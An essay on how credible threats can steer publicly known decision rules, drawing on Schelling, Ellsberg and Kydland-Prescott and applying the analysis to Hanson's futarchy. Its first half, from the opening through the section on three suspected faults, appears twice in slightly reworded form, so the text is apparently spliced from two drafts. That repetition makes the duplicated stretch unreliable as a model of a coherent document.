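# How Credible Threats Can Exploit Publicly Known Decision Rules

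## How a threat can steer a rule that always follows its estimate

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns an estimate of each option's value into a choice. For example, a government office might approve every project whose forecast benefits exceed its costs, and a firm might settle any lawsuit it can settle for less than the expected cost of a trial. Institutions often announce their rules publicly so that outsiders can check the decisions and officials have less room for favouritism. Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would extend the idea to national government. Voters would define welfare, and policies would pass when betting markets estimate they would raise it.

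Anyone who knows the rule can work out what would change its decision. An outsider who credibly threatens harm if one option is chosen lowers that option's estimated value, and the rule then selects the other. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly under the headings of bargaining, deterrence and blackmail. It arises in practice when kidnappers, ransomware gangs or failing banks deal with someone whose response they can predict. It is still disputed whether the weakness is that the decision is predictable or that it responds to threats at all.

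### One threat in numbers

The target is the person or institution whose decision is at stake, and the threatener is the outsider who promises harm. The status quo is worth 100 to the target. The threatener wants a change that would lower this to 96 and gain the threatener 4. The target rejects the change on its merits, since 100 is more than 96. The threatener then promises to destroy 6 of the target's value if the target refuses, though carrying out the threat would lose the threatener 1.

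| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat; things stay as they are | 100 | 0 |
| Threat; target concedes | 96 | 4 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener carries it out | 94 | −1 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener backs down | 100 | 0 |

If the target believes the promise, it compares 96 for conceding with 94 for refusing, and concedes. Its arithmetic is correct. The threatener could have asked for more, because conceding beats refusing for any demand below 6, and an outsider who knows the rule can work out that limit in advance. Other threateners can then make the same demand, and after ten such concessions the target has 60 left.

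### What makes a threat credible

In the last two rows, the target has refused, and the threatener must either carry out pointless destruction, losing 1, or walk away and lose nothing. A sensible threatener walks away, so a target that foresees this refuses. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he had given in 1959, described a game with the same structure, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener or is irrational.

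The economist Thomas Schelling centred his theory on commitment, which means binding oneself in advance in a way others can observe. According to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a threat is distinctive because the threatener says that, if the target refuses, it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Words alone cannot make the threat credible. The threatener has to change its own situation beforehand so that doing the harm becomes its better or only choice, and the target has to see the change. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read, and then saw it used for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

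A threatener can make a threat believable in several ways. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop has removed the option of yielding. A claimant can pass his case to an insurance company, which will sue over small sums because its reputation in later cases depends on it. The threatener can also set a penalty for backing down, and in the model a fairly small one is enough. If he deposits 2 with a third party and forfeits it by backing down, he loses more than the 1 he would lose from destruction, so the threat becomes believable. However, the other side can buy a release from the third party, as Schelling (1956) pointed out for contracts of this kind in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A commitment is therefore firmest when nobody is available to renegotiate it.

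Ellsberg's list of techniques includes binding oneself, putting up forfeits, and two that need no contract: making the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and seeming or being irrational. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a case from December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter with a note saying it was acid and she would throw it. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and led to a longer sentence, but the teller still filled her bag. When police arrested her during a later attempt, the glass held tap water.

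The teller's doubts did not save the money because conceding can be the better choice even when the threat may be a bluff. Let p be the probability that the threatener carries out the harm. Refusing is then worth 100 − 6p, which is less than the 96 from conceding once p exceeds two thirds. In general, the target concedes when p is greater than the demand divided by the harm. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy $10,000 of his at a cost to herself of $500. A Bob who cares only about his expected money should pay if he thinks the chance of destruction is above one in ten. The teller risked a burned face to protect somebody else's money, so his threshold was close to zero. Banks responded with locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

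A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took roughly the opposite view, which Schelling rejected. If the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat in the model rises from 1 to 10, but it has bound itself and the target knows it, the target still prefers 96 to 94. The threatener still gains 4 and never has to bear the loss of 10. The size of that loss begins to matter when the threatener is unsure how the target will reply. If it puts the chance of concession at q, a binding threat brings it 4q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above one fifth. With a loss of 10, q would have to be above about 71 per cent. Schelling accepted that the possibility of error brings the theory somewhat closer to Luce and Raiffa's view. The one-in-five threshold will matter whenever a target tries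 to look tougher than it is.

### Better in the single case, worse as a policy

If everyone knows that the target never concedes, a threatener that binds itself to the destruction will have to go through with it and lose 1, while one that stays away loses nothing. A rational threatener therefore stays away, and the target keeps its 100. Such a target has a refusal policy, a standing commitment to reject demands backed by threats even when conceding would leave it better off in the case at hand. The target does better by conceding once it faces a binding threat (96 against 94), but refusing is the better general policy for responding to threats (100 against 96).

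Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce is not the one that is best to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic statement of the problem, considers a flood plain where society would rather have no houses. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would not settle. But they know that once the houses stand, flood protection will be the best choice, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. No one in this example acts maliciously, and the government never chooses badly given the situation it faces. The same problem arises with patents, except that there it discourages something society wants. Once an invention exists, the efficient choice is to deny the inventor protection, but a government that always did so would see fewer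 inventions.

Their general argument covers two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be the private decisions, π₁ and π₂ the policies, and S the social value of the whole sequence. The private decision in the first period depends on the policy people expect in the second, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). A policymaker who chooses the best π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as fixed. A policymaker who chooses the best plan at the start also takes into account the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the total effect of x₁ on S. The two plans agree only if that product is zero.

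In the threat model, x₁ is the outsider's decision whether to threaten and π₂ is the target's reply. If the threat is held fixed, switching from conceding to refusing lowers the target's payoff by 2, from 96 to 94. But the switch also removes the threat, which raises the payoff by 6, from 94 to 100. A rule that compares only the currently available options includes the loss of 2 but leaves out the gain of 6.

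Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when the policymaker weighs the whole future, because nothing makes the policymaker take into account how a later decision affects earlier expectations. People don't need to forecast policy exactly for the problem to arise; they only need some knowledge of how decisions respond to circumstances. Both points also apply to threats. A target with excellent forecasts still concedes, and a threatener doesn't need to have read a published rule if it has watched a few earlier decisions.

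An outsider may not believe the announced refusal policy, knowing that the target does better by 2 if it concedes to a binding threat. The target therefore needs a commitment, as the threatener did. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how a target can declare publicly that it will never give in, so that it would lose its reputation if it did. In the model, any loss above 2 is enough. Schelling collected more mechanical commitments, such as the time lock on a bank vault and the numbered traffic ticket. The officer writes the licence number on the ticket before speaking to the driver, so no threat from the driver can stop it.

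### Three suspected faults

The rules "always refuse" and "always pick the higher estimate" are equally public and equally deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in their choices. Yet "always refuse" keeps 100, while "always pick the higher estimate" ends with 96. The comparison matters because people who notice that a published rule invites threats tend to blame its publicity or its rigidity, and the model lets us examine each explanation separately.

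A target that refuses threats benefits when its policy is known, while one that concedes is harmed. If the refusal policy is hidden, a threatener who guesses that the chance of concession is above one fifth will commit to its threat, meet a refusal, and carry out the harm, which leaves the target with 94. A target that would concede gains from secrecy only if outsiders think it is tougher than it is. In a 1959 RAND paper excerpted in *Randomization of threats and promises* (2009), Schelling made the broader point that, outside games of pure conflict, a player often wants the other side to anticipate its play correctly.

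Being deterministic does not hurt the target here either, because the refusal policy already secures 100, the most the target can have, and no mixture of replies could improve on that. Randomising may still help where outright refusal is impossible or would harm the target too much. For instance, a player could accept unfair demands only with a set probability. Kydland and Prescott noted in a footnote that a randomised strategy is optimal in some games against other agents, while deterministic strategies suffice in games against nature.

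The remaining possible cause is that the target takes its estimate as given, without asking whether a threat produced it. The two rules differ on this point. The yielding target counts the threatened loss of 6 against refusal, as it would a loss from bad weather. The refusing target leaves that loss out and compares 100 with 96, as it would if there were no threat. Based on the model alone, I think this is the most likely cause, but the model leaves out the practical difficulty of telling threats from other kinds of bad news, which the target must be able to do.

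## How a threat can steer a rule that always follows its estimate

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns an estimate of each option's value into a choice. For example, a government office might approve every project whose forecast benefits exceed its costs, and a firm might settle any lawsuit it can settle for less than the expected cost of a trial. Institutions often publish their rules because this lets outsiders check the decisions and leaves officials less room for favouritism. Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would extend the idea to national government. Voters would define welfare, and policies would pass when betting markets estimated that they would raise it.

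Anyone who has read the rule also knows what would change its decision. An outsider who credibly threatens harm if the rule selects one option can lower that option's estimated value enough that the rule selects the other. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in work on bargaining, deterrence and blackmail. It arises in practice when kidnappers, ransomware gangs or failing banks deal with someone whose reply they can guess. It is still disputed whether the rule is vulnerable because its decisions are predictable or because they respond to threats at all.

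### One threat in numbers

The target is the person or institution making the decision, and the threatener is the outsider who promises harm. The status quo is worth 100 to the target. The threatener wants a change that would lower this to 96 and bring the threatener 4. The target would reject the change on its merits, so the threatener promises to destroy 6 of the target's value if it refuses. The threatener would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

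| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat; things stay as they are | 100 | 0 |
| Threat; target concedes | 96 | 4 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener carries it out | 94 | −1 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener backs down | 100 | 0 |

If the target believes the promise, it compares 96 with 94 and concedes. Its arithmetic is correct. The threatener could have asked for more, because conceding beats refusing for any demand below 6, and an outsider who knows the rule can calculate that limit in advance. Conceding once also doesn't prevent further threats. Ten threateners making the same demand in turn would leave the target with 60.

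### What makes a threat credible

The last two rows show the threatener's difficulty. Once the target has refused, the threatener can either lose 1 by causing pointless destruction or walk away and lose nothing. A sensible threatener walks away, so a target that foresees this refuses. Ellsberg described a game with the same structure in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which he had given as a lecture in 1959. In his game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. He argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener or is irrational.

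The economist Thomas Schelling put this at the centre of his theory. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a threat as a claim that the threatener will respond to refusal with an act it would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time came. Words alone cannot make this claim credible, so the threatener has to change its own situation beforehand to make the harm its better choice or its only one, and the target has to see the change. Binding oneself in advance in this visible way is called commitment. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read, and then watched it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

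A threatener can make a threat believable in several ways. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop has removed the option of yielding. A claimant can pass his case to an insurance company, which will go to court because its reputation in later cases depends on it. The threatener can also arrange to lose something by backing down. In the model, a fairly small penalty is enough. If the threatener deposits 2 with a third party and forfeits it by backing down, the threat becomes believable because backing down loses 2 and destruction loses only 1. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that the other side can get around a contract of this kind by buying a release from the third party. A commitment is therefore firmest when nobody is available to renegotiate it.

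Ellsberg's list of techniques includes binding oneself and putting up forfeits, and adds two that need no contract: making the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a case from December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter with a note saying it was acid and she would throw it. Throwing it would only have lengthened her sentence, but the teller still filled her bag. When police caught her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water.

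Doubt did not protect the money, because conceding can be the better choice even when the threat might not be carried out. If the threatener carries out the harm with probability p, refusing is worth 100 − 6p and conceding is worth 96, so the target concedes once p exceeds two thirds. In general, the target concedes when p is greater than the demand divided by the harm. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost to herself of $500. If Bob cares only about his expected money, he should pay if he thinks the chance of destruction is above one in ten. The teller risked a burned face by refusing and would lose only somebody else's money by complying, so his threshold was close to zero. Banks responded with locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

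A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling held this against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who took roughly the opposite view. Raising the threatener's loss in the model from 1 to 10 does not change the outcome if the threatener has bound itself and the target knows it. The target still prefers 96 to 94, so the threatener still collects 4 and never has to carry out the destruction that would lose it 10. The size of the loss matters when the threatener is unsure of the reply. If it puts the chance of concession at q and stands to lose 1, a binding threat brings it 4q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above one fifth. If it stands to lose 10, q must be above about 71 per cent. Schelling accepted that the possibility of error moves the theory partway back towards Luce and Raiffa's view.

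### Better in the single case, worse as a policy

Now suppose everyone knows that the target never concedes. A threatener that binds itself to the destruction must carry it out and lose 1, while one that stays away loses nothing. A rational threatener therefore stays away, and the target keeps its 100. The target is following a refusal policy, a standing commitment to reject demands backed by threats even when conceding would leave it better off in the case at hand. Conceding is better once the target faces a binding threat (96 against 94), but a known policy of refusing leaves it with 100, compared with 96 under a policy of conceding.

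Economists call this time inconsistency: the best policy to announce is not the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic example, in which nobody means any harm. Society would rather have no houses on a certain flood plain, and people would not settle there if they knew the government would never build dams and levees. But they know that once the houses stand, flood protection will be the best policy, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. The government never chooses badly given the situation it faces. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to deny the inventor protection, but a government that always did so would see fewer inventions.

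Their general argument covers two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be the private decisions, π₁ and π₂ the policies, and S the social value of the whole sequence. The private decision in the first period depends on the policy people expect in the second, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). A policymaker who chooses the best π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as fixed. The condition for the best plan chosen at the start has an additional term, the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the total effect of x₁ on S. The two plans agree only if that product is zero.

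In the threat model, x₁ is the outsider's decision whether to threaten and π₂ is the target's reply. If the threat is held fixed, switching from conceding to refusing lowers the target's payoff from 96 to 94. But the switch also removes the threat, which raises the payoff from 94 to 100. A rule that ranks only the currently available options counts the loss of 2 and omits the gain of 6.

Kydland and Prescott point out that the problem arises even when the policymaker weighs the whole future, because there is no way to make the later decision take into account its effect on earlier expectations. They add that people don't need to forecast policy exactly, since some knowledge of how decisions respond to circumstances is enough. Both points apply to threats. A target with excellent forecasts still concedes, and a threatener that has watched a few earlier decisions doesn't need to have read a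 published rule.

The refusal policy also has a credibility problem. When a binding threat arrives, the target does better by 2 if it concedes, and an outsider who understands this may not believe the target's announcement that it will refuse. The target therefore needs a commitment, just as the threatener did. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how a target can declare publicly that it will never give in, so that it would lose its credibility if it did. In the model, any loss above 2 is enough to make refusing the better choice. Schelling collected more mechanical examples, such as the time lock on a bank vault, or the numbered traffic ticket on which an officer writes the licence number before speaking to the driver, so that the driver can't stop the ticket with a threat.

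### Three suspected faults

"Always refuse" and "always pick the higher estimate" are equally public and equally deterministic, meaning that each gives the same choice every time for the same estimates. Yet someone who always refuses keeps 100, while someone who always picks the higher estimate ends with 96. This gives reason to doubt that a published rule invites threats because it is public or rigid, though people will probably blame one or the other.

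Public knowledge of a target's policy hurts the target if it concedes and helps it if it refuses. If a refusal policy is hidden, a threatener who puts the chance of concession above one fifth will commit to the threat, be refused, and carry out the harm, which leaves the target with 94. A target that would concede gains from secrecy only if outsiders think it tougher than it is. Schelling made the wider point in a 1959 RAND paper, excerpted in *Randomization of threats and promises* (2009), that outside games of pure conflict, a player often wants the other side to anticipate its play correctly.

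The target loses nothing by being deterministic here either, because the refusal policy already secures 100, the most the target can have. Randomising may still help where always refusing would do a player too much harm. The player could, for instance, accept unfair demands only with a set probability. Kydland and Prescott remarked in a footnote that a randomised strategy is optimal in some games against other agents, while deterministic strategies suffice in games against nature.

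The remaining possible cause is that the rule takes the estimate as given, without asking whether a threat produced it. The two rules differ on this point. The yielding target counts the threatened loss of 6 against refusing, just as it would count a loss from bad weather. The refusing target leaves the loss out and compares 100 with 96, as it would without a threat. On the model alone, this is the most likely cause. But a target can leave threats out only if it can tell them from other kinds of bad news, which is harder than it sounds.

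### Threats, warnings, rewards and false estimates

A lender tells a borrower that it will repossess his car unless he pays by Friday. This lowers the estimated value of not paying, just as a threat would, but the lender recovers money by repossessing and will do it whatever the borrower's reputation. In the model, the −1 in the third row becomes, say, +1. A borrower with a well-known policy of refusing still loses the car. Schelling proposed calling such cases "warnings". For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. Conceding to a warning can be right both in the single case and as a policy.

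The useful test is whether the target would still face the harm if everyone had known from the start that it would refuse. Unfortunately, the answer depends on the past and on someone else's motives. Schelling noticed that a threatener who commits itself before speaking is really giving a warning, since by then it would carry out the harm. When the target decides, both kinds of outsider present it with the same 94. Suppose a firm says it will leave town unless it gets a tax break. If moving would be profitable anyway, this is a warning; if not, it is a threat or a bluff. Only the firm knows its costs, and it has every reason to make a threat or bluff look like a warning. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by whether an action leaves the other party worse off than a "default option", but acknowledges that this notion is vague.

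Rewards look easier to deal with than threats. If an outsider valued the change at 7 and offered the target 5 for it, the target would end with 101, and a reputation for taking such offers would attract more of them. According to the text *credible commitments*, from the University of California, San Diego, a threat is also costly to its maker when it fails, whereas a promise is costly when it succeeds. Even so, an offer to reward one player can serve as a threat to another. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) analysed an extortioner who demands a fee from one player and, if refused, pays another player to do something that hurts the first. Suppose a shop earns 100 while its rival keeps prices steady and 94 if the rival cuts them. An outsider binds itself to subsidise the price cut unless the shop hands over 4. The shop ends with 96 if it pays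 and 94 if it refuses, although nobody has promised to punish anyone. The extortioner has no rational motive to pay the subsidy after a refusal, so the scheme needs a binding commitment and counts as a threat under the test above. Ramírez and colleagues point to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that execute agreed terms automatically, as a new source of such commitments.

Falsifying the estimate is a different kind of attack from making a credible threat. An outsider might forge a report so that refusal appears to be worth 94 when it is really worth 100, and better measurement would expose the forgery. Better measurement does not help against a credible threat, because the threat makes refusal really worth 94. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. He could lie, or he could make an enforceable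 bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, show the seller the contract, and truthfully say that he will not go higher. A bluff is like a forged report because the target wrongly thinks the threatener has bound itself, and would refuse if better informed.

### When refusal fails

A policy of refusing threats works by changing what the threatener decides beforehand, so it fails when it cannot influence that decision. The simplest case is a threatener who is already committed. Schelling advised showing obstinacy before the other side commits itself, since it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with the committed threat. A target that refuses at that point gets 94 instead of 96, and can justify the loss only by its effect on later threateners. Both sides may also commit without knowing that the other has. Schelling imagined bargainers who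 negotiate by letter and are bound once they sign, so two incompatible final offers can cross in the post. Better foresight does not necessarily help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents who can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious winner, because the threatener may foresee refusal and give up, or the target may foresee a binding threat and comply.

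Some threateners do not respond to incentives. Schelling remarked that threats often cannot control madmen or small children, and a promise to refuse is no better at deterring a threatener who ignores the consequences. Even a threatener who weighs them may lose nothing by carrying out the threat. The break-even chance of concession then falls from one fifth to zero, and the threatener loses nothing by threatening even a target with a firm reputation for refusing. Later gains can also cancel the loss from a single encounter, since a gang that carries out one threat makes its next one more believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such reputational effects work against the threatener in most cases.

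Refusal can be the better policy even if these exceptions are common. Suppose a fraction s of threats arrive despite the policy, and the threatener carries out each one. Refusing then leaves the target with 100 − 6s on average, against 96 for a target that always concedes. Refusal is therefore better as long as s is below two thirds, which means it has to deter just over one threat in three. If the harm were 12 instead of 6, it would have to deter more than two in three, which is one reason a government might hold firm when money is at stake but waver when a hostage's life is. If concessions attract threats that would not otherwise have come, refusal can be better even if it deters a smaller share of threats.

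## Hanson's futarchy and threats to harm the nation

Futarchy would apply a rule of this kind to a whole country. The fullest account of it is Hanson (2007), *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the author's version of a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013. One of the thirty-three objections Hanson discusses is that somebody might harm the country to sway a decision, and he answers it in a few sentences.

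### How a proposal becomes law

Elected representatives define national welfare, and agencies measure it afterwards. Hanson's simplest definition is an average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, discounted by a few per cent a year. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness.

Someone then proposes a policy, probably for a fee. A decision market compares the proposal N with the status quo Q, using a separate betting market to estimate the outcome of each option. Let W be measured welfare on a scale from zero to one. In the first market, traders buy an asset that pays W dollars if N becomes law, using a fraction of an asset that pays one dollar if N becomes law. Both assets are worthless if N fails, so traders need to consider only the futures in which it passes. A trader who gives 0.6 of the second asset for one of the first is betting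 that welfare in those futures will average at least 0.6. The price therefore estimates E[W|N], the expected welfare given N. A second market estimates E[W|Q] in the same way.

The first estimate must be "clearly" higher than the second, because prices move for accidental reasons. In one illustration, Hanson asks for a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A proposal that meets the test becomes law immediately and overrides any conflicting law outside the constitution, unless a further market vetoes it. *Futarchy*, Hanson's short manifesto, states the rule in one sentence, with no step at which an official could decline to follow the estimate.

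The threat in the numerical model also works against futarchy. Let N be the change that would lower welfare from 100 to 96. If traders believe that an outsider will destroy 6 units of welfare unless N passes, their estimates become 96 with N and 94 without it. If a lead of 2 is clear enough, N becomes law, as the outsider demanded.

### Hanson's answer on deliberate harm

A similar worry had already ended the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. The market would have estimated trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy choices. According to Sethi (2026), members of Congress from both parties attacked the Pentagon's plan in 2003, and it was abandoned almost as soon as it became public. Critics feared that terrorists would profit by betting on their own attacks, or would bet against those attacks to mislead the intelligence agencies.

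Hanson replies that people can already bet on harm they intend to cause, by selling a company's shares short and then damaging the company, but almost never do. The closest example he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's share price fell, then set off a malicious program in a thousand of its computers. The program caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall and investigators soon caught him. Hanson adds that few people can damage a whole company, that fewer still can damage a nation, and that criminals who can do harm seem to prefer simple extortion, as in protection rackets.

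That last remark is not very reassuring when the threat is meant to extort a government decision. Hanson considers this case and correctly points out that harm which would happen whatever the government decided lowers both estimates of national welfare equally, so it leaves the comparison unchanged. To bias the decision, a person must be committed to harming national welfare substantially if it goes one way but not if it goes the other. Hanson adds that this person must also either have the money to bet heavily on the outcome or convince wealthy speculators that the commitment is real. He concludes that the scenario seems unlikely.

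### A believed threat needs no bets

The further requirement adds very little. In futarchy, a threat has to convince the traders. Suppose a neighbouring state announces that it will close a shipping canal unless N passes, and traders believe it. Anyone who still pays 100 for welfare under the status quo expects to lose 6 if the status quo stands, so traders lower their offers and the price falls to 94, even though the neighbour has not placed a bet.

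Betting markets react this way to people who control an outcome. The chapter *The Iowa Electronic Markets* describes a contract that paid $1 if Colin Powell's name went forward for the Republican presidential nomination in 1996. On the morning of 8 November 1995, Powell announced only that he would hold a press conference that day. Within minutes the price dropped from above 60 cents to almost zero, more than seven hours before he spoke.

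Hanson has a much stronger answer to traders who push prices to buy a policy. If a rich trader moves a price away from the truth, others can profit by moving it back. The Iowa chapter also describes a case in which, one evening in October 2004, two traders drove the price of John Kerry's expected vote share from 48.8 cents to 70 cents in six minutes. A little over an hour later, the lowest offer to sell was back at 48.2 cents. But when a threat is real, 94 is the correct price, and a trader who tries to push it back to 100 will lose money. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson maintains that prices become more accurate when traders expect manipulation, but even if he is right, greater accuracy helps only against bluffs.

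If the neighbour might be bluffing, traders would have good reason to investigate whether it could afford to close its own canal, and someone inside its government might bet anonymously that it would back down. Hanson imagines a similar case, in which a junior employee bets anonymously that his company would do better without its chief executive.

Betting could also help the threatener by making its threat credible, which Hanson does not discuss. In the model, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out the threat, so it would rather back down. Suppose it sells bets on welfare under the status quo, so that it gains half a point for every point by which welfare falls. If N passes, the bets are void. If N fails, destroying 6 earns the threatener 3 on the bets, more than the 1 it loses by carrying out the threat, so it now prefers to do the harm. Any stake above one sixth of a point per point of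 welfare would be enough. The stake resembles Schelling's contract with a third party, and other traders must be able to see it and know that the threatener cannot quietly buy its way out. But they would then pay only 94 for the bets, so a threatener who met a refusal would still end up 1 worse off, and a reliable refusal policy would still deter it.

### How much harm is enough

Hanson is more convincing when he says that few people can do noticeable harm to a nation. The "clearly higher" test strengthens this point by increasing the harm that a threatener must make traders expect. Suppose a proposal needs a lead of at least 1 point. To force through a policy that would harm the country by 4 points, a threatener must lower the estimate for the status quo by 5. If it threatens 6 points of harm, traders must see at least a five-sixths chance that it will carry out the threat, compared with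 two thirds when any lead is enough. A gang or a single firm may be unable to move the national estimate by even 1 point.

The same margin, which protects the status quo by requiring clear evidence for change, also makes it easier to block a good policy. If a proposal would raise welfare from 100 to 104, a threatener only has to bring the estimate below 101, rather than below 100. Threatening to destroy 6 if the proposal passes is enough, as long as traders think the threat is more than 50% likely to be carried out.

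Hanson's way of handling small decisions also reduces the harm a threatener must be able to do. Since a single stadium would not noticeably affect national welfare, he suggests using the national market to approve a general policy for stadiums, and local markets to decide on each one by estimating its effect on, say, regional welfare or the stadium's profits. A football club that threatens to leave town unless the city builds it a new ground could hardly move an estimate of national welfare, but it might easily move an estimate of the city's. Many more people can harm a city than a country, and the decision would follow the local market's estimate just as automatically.

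Elsewhere in the paper, Hanson discusses actors who could make threats even at the national level. These are foreign agents who might want to influence policies that affect them, and powerful groups that could overthrow the government. He also points out that people trying to corrupt the measurement of welfare would have to convince speculators without revealing themselves to the authorities. A domestic saboteur has the same difficulty, but a foreign government or a large employer can often threaten openly and remain beyond the reach of the courts.

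Later discussion of futarchy has mostly been about other weaknesses. *Response to Suri* responds to ten objections from Sunil Suri, none of which concerns a conditional threat. Lizka V (2021), in *Issues with futarchy*, lists sixteen problems, including policies bought by the very rich and firms that bribe pollsters to distort the welfare measure, but does not list conditional threats. Much of the recent argument, in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* and in the critical essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, is about whether conditional prices show what a policy would cause. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that the government should occasionally, at random, not carry out an approved change, but he means this to address that problem, not threats.

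### Whether traders would count the next threat

Hanson writes that the basic rule does not overcome the problem of time inconsistency but "does not obviously make this problem any worse". He would leave governments to bind themselves by the means they already have, such as posting bonds or relying on their reputation abroad. He is wary of giving governments stronger tools because one generation could use them to take advantage of the next.

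His view has some merit, because traders in futarchy have reason to look further ahead than many politicians do. The welfare measure covers the indefinite future at a low discount rate. If conceding today would bring n further threats, each leading to another concession that lowers welfare by 4, traders should value conceding at 96 − 4n. Refusing is worth 94 if it brings no further threats. Traders would therefore favor refusing if conceding brought even one more threat. A politician who expects to leave office next year might ignore that threat.

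But traders should count only the threats that this particular concession would cause. If outsiders already know that the government always follows the higher estimate, they learn nothing new from one more concession. Traders who expect the same number of future threats either way will subtract the same amount from both estimates, so the estimate for conceding will still be 2 higher. Either expectation about future decisions can sustain itself. If outsiders take one refusal as a sign that the government will refuse again, they stop making threats, which makes the refusal worthwhile. If they expect it to concede next time regardless, refusing gains nothing. A president could try to settle the matter by announcing a policy and staking her reputation on it. In futarchy, the decision depends on what thousands of traders expect of one another, and nobody can make such an announcement for them.

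In other respects, futarchy probably makes the problem worse. The two prices are public, so a threatener can watch the gap between them and work out how much more harm it needs to threaten. An official who would have refused out of anger or principle no longer has a say. Under Hanson's illustrative fees, anyone may propose a policy for $100,000, and the government pays back ten times that if the proposal passes. A threatener could therefore propose its own demand and collect $1 million when the market approved it.

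### Changing what counts as welfare

Some governments have to appease powerful groups that could otherwise overthrow them. Hanson suggests that instead of giving these groups money or wasteful local projects, the country could give the outcomes they favour more weight in the welfare measure. If an army cares about the border, for example, every future policy would then take more account of the border.

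This could reduce the burden of appeasing the army, because traders would look for the policies that satisfied it with the least harm to everyone else. It is still a lasting concession, since the extra weight affects every later decision until representatives remove it. Appeasing the generals may be sensible if their talk of a coup is a warning, but if it is a threat, other groups will learn to make threats too. The generals also have reason to doubt the bargain, because a future legislature could remove the weight once the danger had passed.

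Representatives could instead support refusal by telling the agencies to leave out of the welfare measure any loss inflicted to carry out a threat. The market would then reject the demand, as the refusing target did in the model. Or they could deduct a penalty of more than 2 from welfare whenever the government concedes. Hanson's design seems to allow this, since the measure can count some actions as good or bad in themselves, and he suggests a large negative weight for violations of basic rights. He would want courts to strike down a definition that dictates a policy, such as a huge bonus for building a particular road, but a general penalty for giving in to threats looks more like the protection of rights.

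Applying it is difficult. Years later, the agencies might have to decide how much of a recession was caused by someone carrying out a threat and how much would have happened anyway. They would also have to distinguish a tax cut made as a concession from one that was a good idea in its own right. If they mistook a warning for a threat, market prices would not reflect a real danger that refusal could not prevent.

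Representatives could also repeal the penalty once a binding threat has arrived, because they would then have the same reason to concede that led the market to favor conceding before. Hanson would allow the democratic side of the government to be slow, perhaps with large legislatures and staggered terms. That slowness would help against some threats, because a threatener who needs an answer within a month gains little from a legislature that takes a year to change its definition of welfare. One who can wait a year may still succeed.

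### The veto and the courts

The veto in Hanson's full rule guards against mistakes in the definition of welfare. Before a proposal becomes law, traders in another market estimate its effect on welfare as representatives will define it after some delay, such as a year. If prices in that market clearly indicate a loss, the proposal fails. The decision does not have to wait for the later definition, because traders bet in advance on what it will be.

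A threat usually passes this test as easily as the first one. The canal closure would also reduce welfare under next year's definition, so conceding still leads by 96 to 94. The veto helps only if traders expect representatives to introduce a penalty for concessions. If the penalty would be 3 and traders put its probability at r, conceding is worth 96 − 3r, which falls below 94 once r exceeds two thirds, before allowing for any margin. So the veto can only bring forward a refusal that representatives are already likely to support. It also does nothing against a threatener who wants to prevent a change, because a veto can only stop proposals.

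Constitutional limits offer better protection because they do not depend on the market's estimate. Hanson would let courts reject policies that violate stated rights, and the market cannot override the constitution. If an outsider demands that the government imprison a journalist and the constitution forbids it, the estimated harm from refusing does not matter. As with Schelling's time lock on a bank vault, an outsider who understands this has no reason to make the demand.

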